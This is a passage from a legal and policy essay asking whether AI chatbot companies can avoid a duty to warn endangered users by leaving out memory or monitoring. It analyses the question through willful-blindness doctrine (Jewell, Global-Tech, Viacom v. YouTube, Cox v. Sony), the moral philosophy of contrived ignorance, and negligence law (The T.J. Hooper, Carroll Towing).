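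Both explanations may be true. The button was a poor detector, but in the email Hurley gave the legal risk as the reason to remove it. The founders might have kept a better detector, or it might have alarmed them more.

Viacom also described YouTube's rejection of a tool that resembles a proactive feature. In early 2006, a YouTube engineer proposed automatically emailing copyright owners when their material appeared on the site, and thought the tool would take about another day to build. The product manager, Maryrose Dunton, told the engineer to forget it. According to the brief, she said that she hated making life easier for copyright owners and that "we're just trying to cover our asses so we don't get sued". The remark about being sued could mean that the alerts would invite lawsuits, or only that YouTube needed to do no more than the law required.

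By May 2008, YouTube had become willing to use digital fingerprints to detect Viacom's material automatically, even without a licensing deal. The law had not changed, but YouTube now belonged to Google, which had a lawsuit to defend and good commercial reasons to get along with television companies.

### Children's ages

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires a service to get a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. The law applies to services aimed at children, but it applies to a service for the general public only if the company has actual knowledge that it is collecting a child's information. A general service does not have to ask users their age. If it does ask and a ten-year-old answers honestly, the company has actual knowledge and must follow the law for that child.

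In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission and New York's attorney general about YouTube. The regulators alleged that YouTube had boasted to toy companies about its popularity with children while telling an advertising firm that it had no users under 13 and didn't need to comply with the law. If so, YouTube was denying knowledge it was using to sell advertisements, more than avoiding that knowledge. After the settlement, YouTube required creators to say whether their videos were for children and limited data collection on those that were.

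Newer laws give companies the knowledge they might otherwise have an incentive to avoid. A law California enacted in 2025 requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device, and requires apps to request the resulting age bracket. A developer that receives the bracket counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it ignores the information. The law as passed takes effect in January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how developers will respond. But it should make it much harder for them to remain ignorant of users' ages, without requiring each company to investigate for itself.

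The most serious recent allegation of avoidance also concerns children's ages. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had restricted and suppressed research on harm to children in virtual reality. Savage testified that Meta knew many children under 13 were using its virtual worlds and ignored it. The researchers said lawyers intervened in studies that might have produced inconvenient evidence.

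Meta called the allegations nonsense. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. It also said privacy law requires it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

That last point is legally correct, and it makes the motive hard to judge. A researcher who hears a nine-year-old describe being harassed may have to delete the recording to protect the child's privacy, but that also removes evidence that the child was there. The number of studies doesn't establish the motive either, because a company could approve 180 studies and still refuse the few that would have counted underage users. The researchers' testimony is first-hand evidence of what they experienced, but Meta disputes their account of why it happened.

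### Paying companies to find their own pollution

Environmental law comes closest to a real test, because regulators deliberately changed the rule on self-audits. A factory that audits itself may find that it has broken pollution laws, and the audit report can then be used as evidence against it. Companies complained for years that this discouraged auditing.

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded with an audit policy that lets a company avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds the violation through regular audits, reports it promptly and corrects it. The agency may still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. In the earlier formula, the policy reduces L for companies that look for violations and act on what they find.

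Companies did report their own violations, but these tended to be small. The economist Alexander Pfaff and the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico compared cases under the policy with those from the agency's ordinary enforcement, and found that self-reported cases more often involved paperwork, such as a missing report, and less often involved emissions. Large violations may be rarer at companies that audit themselves, or companies may use the policy to report small problems while quietly fixing large ones, which would still be good for the people living nearby.

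Jodi Short and Michael Toffel later studied which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, as the theory of avoidance predicts. Recent enforcement action against a facility also made it more likely to report. A promise of leniency thus seems to work partly because companies fear that someone else will find the violation.

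Neither study shows how many extra audits the policy caused, because both counted disclosures. When a company discloses nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it never audited itself, found nothing, or found a problem and kept quiet.

The finding about enforcement is the less comforting one for AI companies. An inspector can visit a factory and test the water downstream, but a regulator has no similar way to learn that a company failed to notice a suicidal user unless the user's family finds the conversation and complains.

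### Why smart speakers couldn't call 911

Smart speakers are an example among assistants themselves. Early models could not call 911, the American emergency number, though people might expect a device that can hear a cry for help to be able to call an ambulance.

Part of the reason was regulatory. As a telecommunications lawyer explained for Bloomberg BNA, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then applied its 911 duties only to services with two-way, real-time calling, which had to be able to send the caller's location and a callback number to the dispatcher. Most speakers could only call out. The 911 rules therefore would not have applied to a company that left out incoming calls, whether or not it did so to avoid them.

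IBTimes UK's *RIP landlines* reported in 2017 that Amazon and Google had the technology for phone calls ready but were delaying it because of concerns about privacy, telecom regulation and emergency services. According to BGR's *Here's Why You Can't Use Alexa To Call 911*, emergency calling would also have required customers to pay a monthly surcharge. So regulation probably influenced which features the companies offered.

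But this is weak evidence of a plan to avoid a duty, because a careful engineer might have left out 911 calls even if no rule had existed. A speaker has no satellite positioning, and home internet connections fail. If someone relied on the feature and their call reached the wrong dispatcher, with no address and no way to call back, that could be worse than having no feature.

An August 2019 order extended 911 duties to internet services that let users call ordinary phone numbers but not receive calls from them, according to the FCC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This reduced the advantage of one-way calling, but built-in emergency calls did not become standard on every speaker. Reviewed's *7 ways Alexa and Google Assistant can help keep people with disabilities* describes Google's assistant as unable to call 911 by default, though Nest Aware subscribers could set this up through a phone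 app. Amazon's Alexa could connect users to an agent who would contact emergency services.

The Google feature shows that a safety function can earn money, but relying on subscriptions can leave out the people who most need help in an emergency.

### Chatbots are remembering more

Chatbot makers have been expanding memory, which suggests that they are not mainly trying to avoid knowledge. In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory from a list of saved facts to a user's past conversations. Google gave Gemini a similar feature that August and turned it on by default, and Anthropic brought memory to Claude's paying customers in the autumn. The Raine family sued OpenAI in August, partly over memory, and the companies kept expanding it.

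The incentive model predicts this expansion, since customers like memory and companies can charge for it. The expansion therefore refutes only a crude version of the theory, in which any risk of a duty is enough to keep a company from offering a feature.

Policies on storing conversations are more mixed. In 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers to let it train models on their chats, and for those who agreed it extended storage from 30 days to five years. Google kept Gemini conversations for 18 months by default. If a user turned off that history, Google still kept a copy for up to 72 hours. Conversations that human reviewers had seen could be kept for up to three years. Long storage increases what a company could be accused of having known, but these companies accepted it to improve their products.

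OpenAI normally kept the text that developers sent to its models for up to 30 days to check for misuse. It also offered approved business customers "zero data retention", which left their content out of the logs it used for this monitoring. Anthropic had a similar arrangement. Of everything the companies sell, this looks the most like capability avoidance. A provider that keeps no record can still block a dangerous message as it arrives, but it will struggle to notice that one person has sent 20 of them over a month.

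The demand for zero retention, however, comes largely from customers. A hospital or law firm has its own duties of confidentiality and may not be allowed to leave patients' or clients' information on someone else's computers. The hospital can also keep its own records, so the knowledge can stay with the hospital, which may be better placed than OpenAI to help a patient. The arrangement would be more troubling if a companion app bought zero retention and kept no records either, because then no company could see a user's decline.

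OpenAI also made an exception that is hard to reconcile with a wish to stay ignorant. According to its developer documentation, it scanned uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and kept suspected images for human review, even for customers with zero retention. No federal law required the scan, and each confirmed image created a duty to report that OpenAI could have avoided by not looking.

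The features that matter most for the theory detect danger and earn little or nothing. Here too, OpenAI has recently added more than it has removed, including safety summaries, Trusted Contact alerts and more frequent referrals to the police. But OpenAI is a poor guide to the rest of the industry because it faces dozens of lawsuits and constant press coverage, so neglecting safety might hurt it more than monitoring does. A small, little-known companion app has less reputation to lose and less money for reviewers.

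Avoidance would also be hard to detect. Hurley's email came out only because Viacom, a large media company, sued YouTube and obtained its founders' messages. YouTube had built the button before removing it, so Viacom had something specific to ask about. A chatbot company that decided against monitoring at the planning stage would leave no abandoned feature, and perhaps no written record except a lawyer's advice, which American courts usually let a company keep secret.

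## Does the law of willful blindness reach an assistant built not to know?

If the secret legal advice came out and proved that a chatbot company had left out monitoring to avoid learning which users were in danger, a victim's lawyers would probably accuse the company of willful blindness. Courts often treat people who deliberately avoid confirming a fact as though they knew it, and Lior relied on this to predict that companies could not escape a duty to warn by refusing to look. But the doctrine developed largely in criminal cases about people who had good reason to suspect one particular thing, and it fits a company with a million users much less well.

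### The driver who didn't look

In the leading American case, a stranger in a Tijuana bar offered to sell marijuana to a man named Jewell, then offered him $100 to drive a car across the border. Jewell took the job. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment, and Jewell testified that he hadn't known the marijuana was there. The jury heard evidence that he knew about the compartment but had avoided finding out what was in it, so that he could deny responsibility if officers found the drugs.

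In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a federal appeals court voted nine to four to uphold a drug conviction based on deliberate ignorance, although federal law punished only people who imported or possessed drugs "knowingly". Judge Browning wrote that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they know things even when they aren't certain of them. He also had a practical reason, which was that if only certainty counted, drug traffickers would make sure their couriers were never certain.

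Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote the dissent. The trial judge had told the jury that it could convict if Jewell's ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". Kennedy objected that this purpose can be innocent. He gave the example of a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package on vacation in Mexico. The child might decide to carry it home without finding out what is in it, and he does nothing wrong unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. Kennedy also thought the judge should have told the jury to acquit if Jewell actually believed there were no drugs in the car.

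The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, largely follows Kennedy's dissent. It requires both awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the truth. Under it, jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed otherwise or was merely "negligent, careless, or foolish".

### The landlord's route to work

A later case dealt with what counts as avoidance. Nicholas Janis, a gambler, part-owned a house near Chicago and rented it to acquaintances who used it to take illegal bets by telephone. The government pointed out that the house stood just off his daily route to work. He could easily have driven past to see what his tenants were doing, but he never did.

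Judge Posner found this insufficient in *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990). Janis had shown no curiosity, but he "did nothing to prevent the truth from being communicated to him". The case would have been different if the house had been on the main road and Janis had changed his route for fear of what he would see. Posner accepted that avoidance can also be purely mental, as when someone suppresses their normal curiosity by an effort of will, but he found no evidence that Janis had done this either. The court ordered a new trial.

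A company that never thought of monitoring its chatbot is in much the same position as Janis, the landlord who didn't check what his tenants were doing. A company that removes a working monitoring system because it fears the results is like a landlord who changes his route to work to avoid seeing the house.

### The copied fryer

The Supreme Court settled on a two-part test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. SEB had patented a deep fryer with a cool outer surface. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one there that carried no American patent markings and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired an attorney to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but didn't mention the copying. The attorney missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying fryers to one of SEB's American competitors.

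Pentalpha could be liable for encouraging others to infringe the patent only if it knew about the patent. The Court held that willful blindness meets this requirement. To be willfully blind, a defendant must both believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. This standard requires more than recklessness, which is knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, and more than negligence, which is not knowing of a risk one should have known about. The Court also rejected the lower court's standard of "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, because a defendant could meet it without trying to stay ignorant.

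Pentalpha lost even under the stricter test. The Court could think of no reason for Pentalpha's president, John Sham, to withhold information from the attorney except so that he could deny knowledge later. Kennedy dissented again, this time alone. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, and he thought only legislators should decide whether to punish the two alike.

The decision helps people who sue AI companies in one respect, because it applied the doctrine to a company in a civil suit. But the Court could find both the suspicion and the avoidance in one man, Sham. At a large AI company, one employee may suspect that a user is in danger while an executive who has never met that employee cuts the review team. A plaintiff would have to find one person who did both, or persuade a court to combine one employee's suspicion with another's decision.

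### Three ways of not finding out

The easiest case for a plaintiff would involve a single user. Suppose software flags a man's conversations about killing his ex-wife. A manager sees the flag and switches off the alarm for the man's account before anyone reads the conversations. This is a deliberate act, much like Sham's silence. Whether the manager believed the man was probably dangerous would depend largely on how often such flags had been right. She could hardly deny believing it if nine in ten had turned out to be serious. But if nine in ten had come from people writing crime novels, she might honestly have taken this for another false alarm, and an honest belief is a defense even when it is careless.

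The Court did not give a figure for "high probability". In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2017), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch leaves open the possibility that the required level depends on how much harm is at stake. If so, a one-in-three chance of a murder might be enough, while the same chance of a copied fryer would not.

Even then, the doctrine would cover only the man the software had flagged. If the manager switched off the alarm for everybody, the software would also miss people who became dangerous a month later, but the doctrine wouldn't cover those cases because she had no suspicions about them.

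A company that ends all monitoring after receiving reports of harm has also acted deliberately, and it has very good reason to believe that more harm will follow. In the invented example, where 100 of a million users suffered serious harm each year, the company could be practically certain that some users were in danger, but the chance that any particular user was one of them would be 1 in 10,000. The company is a clear case of willful blindness if a belief about the whole group is enough, but it isn't willfully blind if the law requires a belief about an individual.

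A report that names somebody would remove this difficulty. Jane Doe, for example, told OpenAI who was stalking her. If a company received such a report and then stopped reviewing the named person's account to avoid confirming it, the company would be in the same position as the manager who switched off the alarm.

Never building memory is the hardest of these acts to bring within the doctrine. A company that didn't think of memory resembles Janis, but one that dropped a nearly finished memory feature on legal advice arguably took a step to avoid knowing. The larger problem is timing, because Jewell already had suspicions about the car he was driving. When engineers leave memory out of an assistant, the woman with the blood thinner may not have signed up yet, so nobody can suspect anything about her medicines. The lawyers' memo would prove that the company acted deliberately, but it would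 not be evidence of what anyone believed about her.

Missing memory is also an odd kind of blindness, since the company could still read her March conversation in its logs.

### Knowing about some users or about one

Courts have distinguished general from specific knowledge mainly in cases about counterfeits and pirated videos. The jeweler Tiffany sued eBay because people were selling fake Tiffany goods on its site. According to FindLaw's *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. v. eBay Inc* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York held that eBay would be liable for its sellers' trademark infringement only if it had some knowledge of which listings were fake, beyond a general knowledge that fakes were on sale.

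The court added that a service with reason to suspect infringement may not avoid learning which sales infringe by "looking the other way". But according to the law firm Pattishall, the court declined to hold eBay liable on this ground because eBay had not ignored the information it received. Fant notes in *Reconsidering the Willful Blindness Doctrine in Contributory Trademark Infringement* that other appeals courts have used different standards for willful blindness in trademark cases.

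The same New York court went further in Viacom's lawsuit against YouTube, which brought out Chad Hurley's email about the flagging button. YouTube's employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of all streams contained copyrighted material. An adviser to Google reportedly estimated that premium copyrighted content made up more than 60% of the site and that only a tenth of that content was authorized. Judge Cabranes held in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc* (2012) that such estimates could not, on their own, show that YouTube knew about particular infringements. But a jury could find specific knowledge in emails about particular clips, such as the exchange in which Hurley worried about a CNN clip of the space shuttle and his co-founder Steve Chen wanted to leave it up until CNN's lawyers complained.

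The safe harbor requires a site to remove an infringing video quickly, and Cabranes reasoned that a site can do this only if it knows which video to remove. The same reasoning applies to a duty to warn. A company that knows only that 100 of its million users are in danger doesn't know whose families to call.

Copyright law also states that a site need not monitor its service to keep its safe harbor. Cabranes concluded that this limits the doctrine of willful blindness but does not abolish it, so YouTube could still be willfully blind to specific infringements. The case went back to the trial judge, who found no willful blindness and ruled for YouTube in 2013, according to Midpage's *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube*. The video site Vimeo checked videos' pictures for infringement but not their soundtracks. In *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC* (2016), the appeals court rejected the argument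 that this amounted to a general policy of willful blindness. By analogy, a chatbot company that watches for suicide threats would not be willfully blind to dangerous drug combinations just because it never looks for them.

Finlay-Hunt argues in *Who's Leading the Blind* that the YouTube decision caused confusion, because plaintiffs often accuse a service of blindness to infringement in general, while the safe harbor depends on knowledge of specific cases. To be willfully blind to a particular danger, a company must already suspect it, and it usually needs to have looked at something to become suspicious. A company that reviews flagged chats halfheartedly will form many suspicions that it then fails to follow up, which puts it at greater legal risk than a company that reviews nothing and so suspects nothing. The doctrine therefore gives companies a reason not to look, close to the incentive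 that Justice Ain created when he held Prodigy responsible for its message boards.

One older decision comes closer to punishing a design. Aimster was a file-sharing service that encrypted what its users exchanged, so it could not see which files they were copying. In 2003 Judge Posner's court held that a service could not escape liability by using encryption to keep itself ignorant. But Aimster had also invited its users to break the law, because its tutorial used copyrighted songs as examples of what to share. An assistant without memory doesn't invite anyone to get hurt or commit murder.

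The requirement of specific knowledge is also less fair to chatbot users than it was to Tiffany. Tiffany could search eBay's listings for fakes and report them, and Viacom could search YouTube, but nobody outside an AI company can search a stranger's conversations for threats against them. A court that noticed this difference might be more willing to count general knowledge against the company, but it would have to depart from the most similar cases.

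### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

In March 2026 the Supreme Court made knowledge matter less in copyright law, in a case against Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used for piracy. During the period covered by the lawsuit, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

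Under the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a company is liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. The music companies could prove this intent only by showing that Cox encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. All nine justices sided with Cox, and Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, said that knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it was not enough. The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, reads the decision as apparently rejecting a standard that lower courts had used, under which a company was liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it.

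Willful blindness at most lets a court treat a defendant as someone who knew. If someone who knew wouldn't be liable, proving willful blindness doesn't make the defendant liable either, and the distinction between general and specific knowledge matters much less in this kind of copyright claim.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far. The 1998 law that created the copyright safe harbor protected internet providers that cut off repeat infringers. Providers that face no realistic risk of liability don't need that protection, and Sotomayor warned that Cox was now free to abandon its system of warnings. In the earlier formula, the decision brings L close to zero for internet providers, so they have less reason to avoid knowledge. But C remains, and they have lost a reason to act on what they know.

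Sotomayor would have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted the infringers, which also requires intent. A person who hands someone a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, can be liable for aiding the shooting even without wanting it to happen. Cox had no such certainty about any individual. A notice identified a household's connection, but the infringer might have been a teenager in the house or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Sotomayor compared this to the Smith & Wesson case, which the Court decided in 2025. The gun makers in that case surely knew that some dealers were illegally supplying Mexican cartels, but did not know which ones.

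On this reasoning, a chatbot company would have a weaker case than Cox, because it can usually connect a threat to an account and to everything else the account's owner has typed. Its product also replies to the user, while Cox only carried the traffic.

*Cox* does not decide the lawsuits against OpenAI, because it concerns liability for helping someone else break copyright law, and the Tumbler Ridge families accuse OpenAI mainly of its own carelessness. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) describes the decision as keeping copyright law parallel to patent law. The opinion does not overturn the test from the fryer case. OpenAI's lawyers could still cite *Cox* as a sign that the Court is reluctant to make companies responsible for what they know about their customers.

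### Knowledge without a duty

*Cox* also illustrates a more basic limit. In the cases where willful blindness led to liability, the defendant had done something the law prohibited if done knowingly. Jewell drove drugs across a border, and Pentalpha sold copied fryers. Willful blindness supplied the only missing element, which was knowledge.

A company's failure to warn is unlawful only if it had a duty to warn. OpenAI's staff read Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations, and OpenAI still argues that it had no such duty. If OpenAI is right, a company that deliberately avoided reading them would have no duty either. Willful blindness would count as knowledge, but plaintiffs would still have to show that the company had a duty to warn. The Tumbler Ridge families already have proof of knowledge, and their argument about duty is unresolved.

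If courts recognize a duty, they might extend it to dangers the company should have discovered. Plaintiffs would then hardly need willful blindness, because ordinary carelessness would be enough. The doctrine matters only where a duty exists and depends on actual knowledge, as in the narrow duty Lior proposed.

Willful blindness is more likely to apply to California's rule on break reminders, which depends on knowing that a user is a minor, than to any duty to warn. Suppose a girl mentions her eighth-grade teacher and her thirteenth birthday, and a product manager who sees the chat tells engineers to delete anything that would confirm her age. The company strongly suspects that she is a minor and deliberately avoids confirming it, when knowing would require it to provide the reminders. A court could reasonably say that the company knew. The argument would be much weaker if the manager had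 never seen the chat.

### When is ignorance as bad as knowledge?

Browning made the moral claim that deliberate ignorance and knowledge are equally culpable. This claim would matter even if no court could enforce it, but philosophers of law have mostly found it too simple.

*Contrived Ignorance* (Luban, 1999) starts with the habits of criminal defense lawyers. They rarely ask a client, "Did you do it?" Instead, they ask what evidence the police might have and which witnesses the client spoke to, and they interrupt clients who seem too eager to confess. A lawyer who doesn't know that a client is guilty can keep denying knowing it.

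Luban distinguishes among people who arrange their own ignorance. The "fox" plans to do wrong and stays ignorant just to have a defense ready. Luban considers the fox as guilty as any other deliberate wrongdoer. He judges people with less of a plan by what they would have done if they had known. Someone who would have gone ahead anyway is worse than someone who would have stopped.

A company that saw its chatbot harming lonely users, wanted to keep them talking, and cut monitoring to protect itself in court would be Luban's fox. The company that removed memory on legal advice is harder to classify. It prepared a defense but had no plan to harm anyone, and it would probably have warned the woman with the blood thinner if it had known about her, because a warning would have cost it almost nothing. By Luban's test, it is less culpable than a company that knew and said nothing.

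That test has a weakness, which Sarch illustrates with an example discussed by the legal scholar Kenneth Simons. Deborah is driving safely, but she is so callous that she would keep driving even if she thought it was dangerous. Her callousness is a defect of character, but she does nothing wrong, and it seems unfair to blame her for something she would have done in different circumstances. It is also hard to say what a company would have done, since that might depend on which manager was on duty.

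Deborah Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) compares the drug courier with a defense lawyer who suspects that a client is lying under oath and a doctor who suspects that a patient is lying about pain. All three deliberately avoid finding out the truth, but Hellman argues that the lawyer and the doctor are right to do so. On this view, deliberate ignorance is culpable only when the decision to stay ignorant is unjustified. Presumably a doctor who investigated every patient would drive away some who were really in pain. A chatbot company could similarly argue that checking up on users would drive away some who want to discuss their troubles.

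Hellman's test depends on the reasons that exist, whether or not they were the person's actual reasons. Whether the company was justified in leaving memory out therefore depends on whether users' privacy is a good enough reason to do so. It doesn't matter whether the company sincerely cared about privacy or only wanted to avoid being sued. Douglas Husak and Craig Callender, by contrast, count people as willfully blind only if they stayed ignorant so that they would have a defense. On their view, the lawyers' memo would be the most important document in the case. Sarch cites several federal appeals courts that require this motive and others that don't.

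Hellman's approach seems better for judging the decision, and Husak and Callender's for judging the people who made it. A lawyer who ignored users' safety deserves some blame even if privacy happened to justify the advice. But a company's admirable reason for leaving out a useful feature doesn't make users any safer.

Sarch agrees with Hellman that ignorance must be unjustified to be as bad as knowledge, but thinks unjustified ignorance is not always that bad. In one example, Patty helps her son Charles transport a crate that may contain something illegal. She decides not to look inside because she doesn't want to damage their relationship, and she would have refused to help if she had been certain the contents were illegal. Under the usual test she is willfully ignorant, but Sarch doubts that she is as culpable as someone who knew what was in the crate. In Sarch's account, people have a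 duty to investigate reasonably before they act. Going ahead despite a suspicion is usually reckless, and a bad enough failure to investigate can make it as culpable as acting with knowledge.

This account fits AI companies best because it factors in how easy it would have been to find out. Opening one flagged conversation takes a few minutes and might save a life, so refusing to open it is nearly as bad as reading it and doing nothing. Reading a million unflagged conversations would be expensive and intrusive, so a company that declines hasn't obviously failed to investigate reasonably. In the blood-thinner example, a reasonable investigation would have been to ask the pharmacist's question about other medicines, which doesn't require memory.

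### Declining to make a promise

Luban, Hellman and Sarch write mainly about people who act while avoiding the facts about what they are doing. When a company has merely failed to help, it also matters whether it had a duty to help and how its actions affected that duty.

If, for example, Ann promises to drive Ben to the airport and then stays in bed, she breaks a duty. If she sells her car the night before so that she can't drive him, she has made herself unable to meet a duty she already had, and Ben has just as much reason to be angry. If she refuses to promise in the first place because she likes to sleep late, she never acquires the duty, so she hasn't wronged Ben, though he may be disappointed.

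A company might say that leaving out memory or monitoring is like declining to make a promise. The comparison is often fair for duties to follow up. When an assistant tells a user it will ask tomorrow how she is feeling, it more or less makes a promise on the company's behalf, and the company has made no such promise if its assistant never offers to check on anyone.

The comparison is less convincing for warnings. Ann owes Ben a ride only because she promised him one, but the reason to help somebody in danger is the danger itself, which exists whether or not anyone notices it. A doctor who takes a side street to avoid passing a car crash has broken no promise and abandoned no patient, but most people would still think badly of her. If Spiekermann is right that people ought to find out facts when doing so is easy and useful, the doctor has already failed in that duty by avoiding the duty to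 help.

This has limits, since a doctor doesn't have to drive around looking for crashes. Avoiding a duty to warn can range from blameless to shabby, depending on how easily the company could have noticed the danger, what users would have had to give up for it to do so, and why it chose not to.

In the blood-thinner example, if memory is on and the assistant retrieves the woman's note but still recommends ibuprofen, the company has broken its duty to answer with care. If she switched memory off herself, she is like Ben telling Ann not to bother with the ride, and the company has neither broken nor dodged a duty to remember.

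If the company removed memory on its lawyers' advice, it matters when it did so. Suppose it removed memory in April, after she had mentioned the drug to an assistant that was supposed to remember it. This is like selling the car, because she may have left the drug out of her question in May expecting the assistant to remember it. Clear notice would make the removal much less serious, since she would know to mention the drug again. Removing memory before she ever signed up would be more like refusing to promise, provided that the company didn't let her think the assistant would remember. In either case the company owes her a careful answer in May, because it chose to offer an assistant that answers such questions.

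The company's position is strongest if it never offered memory and she bought the ibuprofen without asking. It gave her no bad advice and broke no promise, and willful blindness would not help her in court because nobody at the company suspected she was taking a blood thinner. Her remaining complaint would be that the company could have built an assistant that would have warned her, and decided not to so that it could protect itself.

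## Can a company be at fault for leaving a capability out?

Willful blindness depends on what somebody at the company suspected. Negligence and product liability law depend more on what a careful company would have done, so a victim can sometimes win without proving that anyone knew or suspected anything. The best-known American decision on a missing safety device concerns two tugboats whose crews didn't hear a weather forecast.

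### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on March 8 they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale caught them off New Jersey the next day, and the last barge in each tow eventually sank with its cargo.

A weather station at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day. The evening forecast came two hours before the tugs passed the breakwater and predicted stronger winds than the morning one. Neither tug received it, because the only radios on board belonged to the masters and didn't work. Four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of the milder morning forecast.

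In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tug owner liable for not supplying its tugs with radios, even though only one towing company did so. A suitable radio cost little and was reasonably reliable. Hand wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

The owner's ignorance of the storm was no excuse, because it resulted from the lack of a working radio. The owner's reason for not supplying one didn't matter either. If a court applied this reasoning to the company that removed memory on legal advice, the woman with the blood thinner wouldn't need the lawyers' memo. She would need to show that a careful company would have included memory, or something that did the same job, and that this would have prevented her bleeding.

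Trade practice would help a plaintiff whose assistant lacked memory more than it helped the barge owners in The T.J. Hooper, a 1932 case about tugs without working radios, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer memory. OpenAI's safety summaries are more like the radios in that case, which only one tug company supplied. Judge Learned Hand wrote that when some in a trade have found a device necessary, a court may conclude that they were right and "the others too slack". A lawyer suing a rival of OpenAI whose assistant can't notice danger building up over several chats could quote that line alongside OpenAI's test results.

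Courts usually defer more to the customs of doctors than to those of tug owners. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington held an eye doctor liable for not testing a 32-year-old for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test patients under 40. Courts and legislatures in several states reacted against the ruling. A chatbot company might cite that reaction, because monitoring a million users to find 100 in danger resembles testing every young patient to find a few with a rare disease. But a company that denies its chatbot is a therapist, as OpenAI does, will have trouble claiming the deference that doctors get.

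The tug owner already owed the barges reasonable care under its towing contract, so Hand decided only what that care required. A company whose assistant answers a question about painkillers likewise owes the user a careful answer. But *The T.J. Hooper* doesn't help a stranger whom a user is planning to attack unless a court first decides that the company owes the stranger a duty. Courts may be reluctant to recognize one. Janger and Twerski's *Functional Tort Principles for Internet Platforms* finds that courts have recently limited the duties of platforms such as Amazon. Using a radio to receive public forecasts also doesn't intrude on anyone's privacy.

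### What a precaution costs and what it prevents

Hand later set out a formula for negligence in another barge case. In January 1944, the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the man who was supposed to look after it had left 21 hours earlier.

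In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand reduced what the barge's owner could recover, because it should have had someone aboard during working hours. Whether a precaution is necessary, he wrote, depends on whether

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident and L is the size of the loss. (Hand's letters have nothing to do with the B and L in the earlier formula about a company's revenue.) If the burden is smaller than the expected loss, leaving the precaution out is negligent.

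In the invented example, monitoring a million users costs $5 per user per year and prevents 30 of 100 harms of $1 million each, a benefit of $30 per user. The 70 harms it doesn't prevent are not part of that benefit. On these figures, a company that owed its users this kind of care would be negligent not to monitor.

Lost privacy could reverse the result, because Hand counted more than money as a burden. He wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". If the average user would pay more than $25 a year to avoid being monitored, leaving monitoring out would not be negligent. Nobody knows that figure, and people who talk to a chatbot about their marriages might pay much more than people who ask for recipes.

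Under the same test, a modest precaution is often better than an ambitious one. Remembering every user's prescriptions would protect the woman with the blood thinner, but so would asking the pharmacist's question, which takes one sentence and also works for new users. A company whose assistant always asked that question would have a good defense for leaving out memory.

Even a company that fails Hand's test may not have to pay damages. A plaintiff must usually prove that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. In the invented example, monitoring would have saved 30 of the 100 victims. If no one can tell which 30, each claim can show only a 30% chance that monitoring would have saved that victim, and all 100 claims could fail. Some states allow damages for a lost chance of survival, but mostly in medical cases.

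The barge owners had evidence that a warning would have worked, because the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a forecast like the evening one. A chatbot user's family might need weeks of messages to show the same thing, and a company that keeps no logs has made that evidence hard to find. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would treat missing or selectively designed logs as evidence of a defective design. A court could then assume that the missing records would have hurt the company's case, or make the company prove its case. That would discourage companies from keeping poor records to protect themselves, but it might also penalize a company that kept none because a hospital had asked it not to.

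### Safer designs

People injured by a product can also sue over its design. Judges often follow the Restatements, summaries of American common law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Second Restatement, whose main section on products dates from 1965, focused on what ordinary consumers would expect. The Third, from 1998, requires the victim to identify a "reasonable alternative design", meaning a practical change that would have made the product safer. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, contrasts the two approaches. *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an essay on AI policy, notes that the newer one is more like negligence than strict liability.

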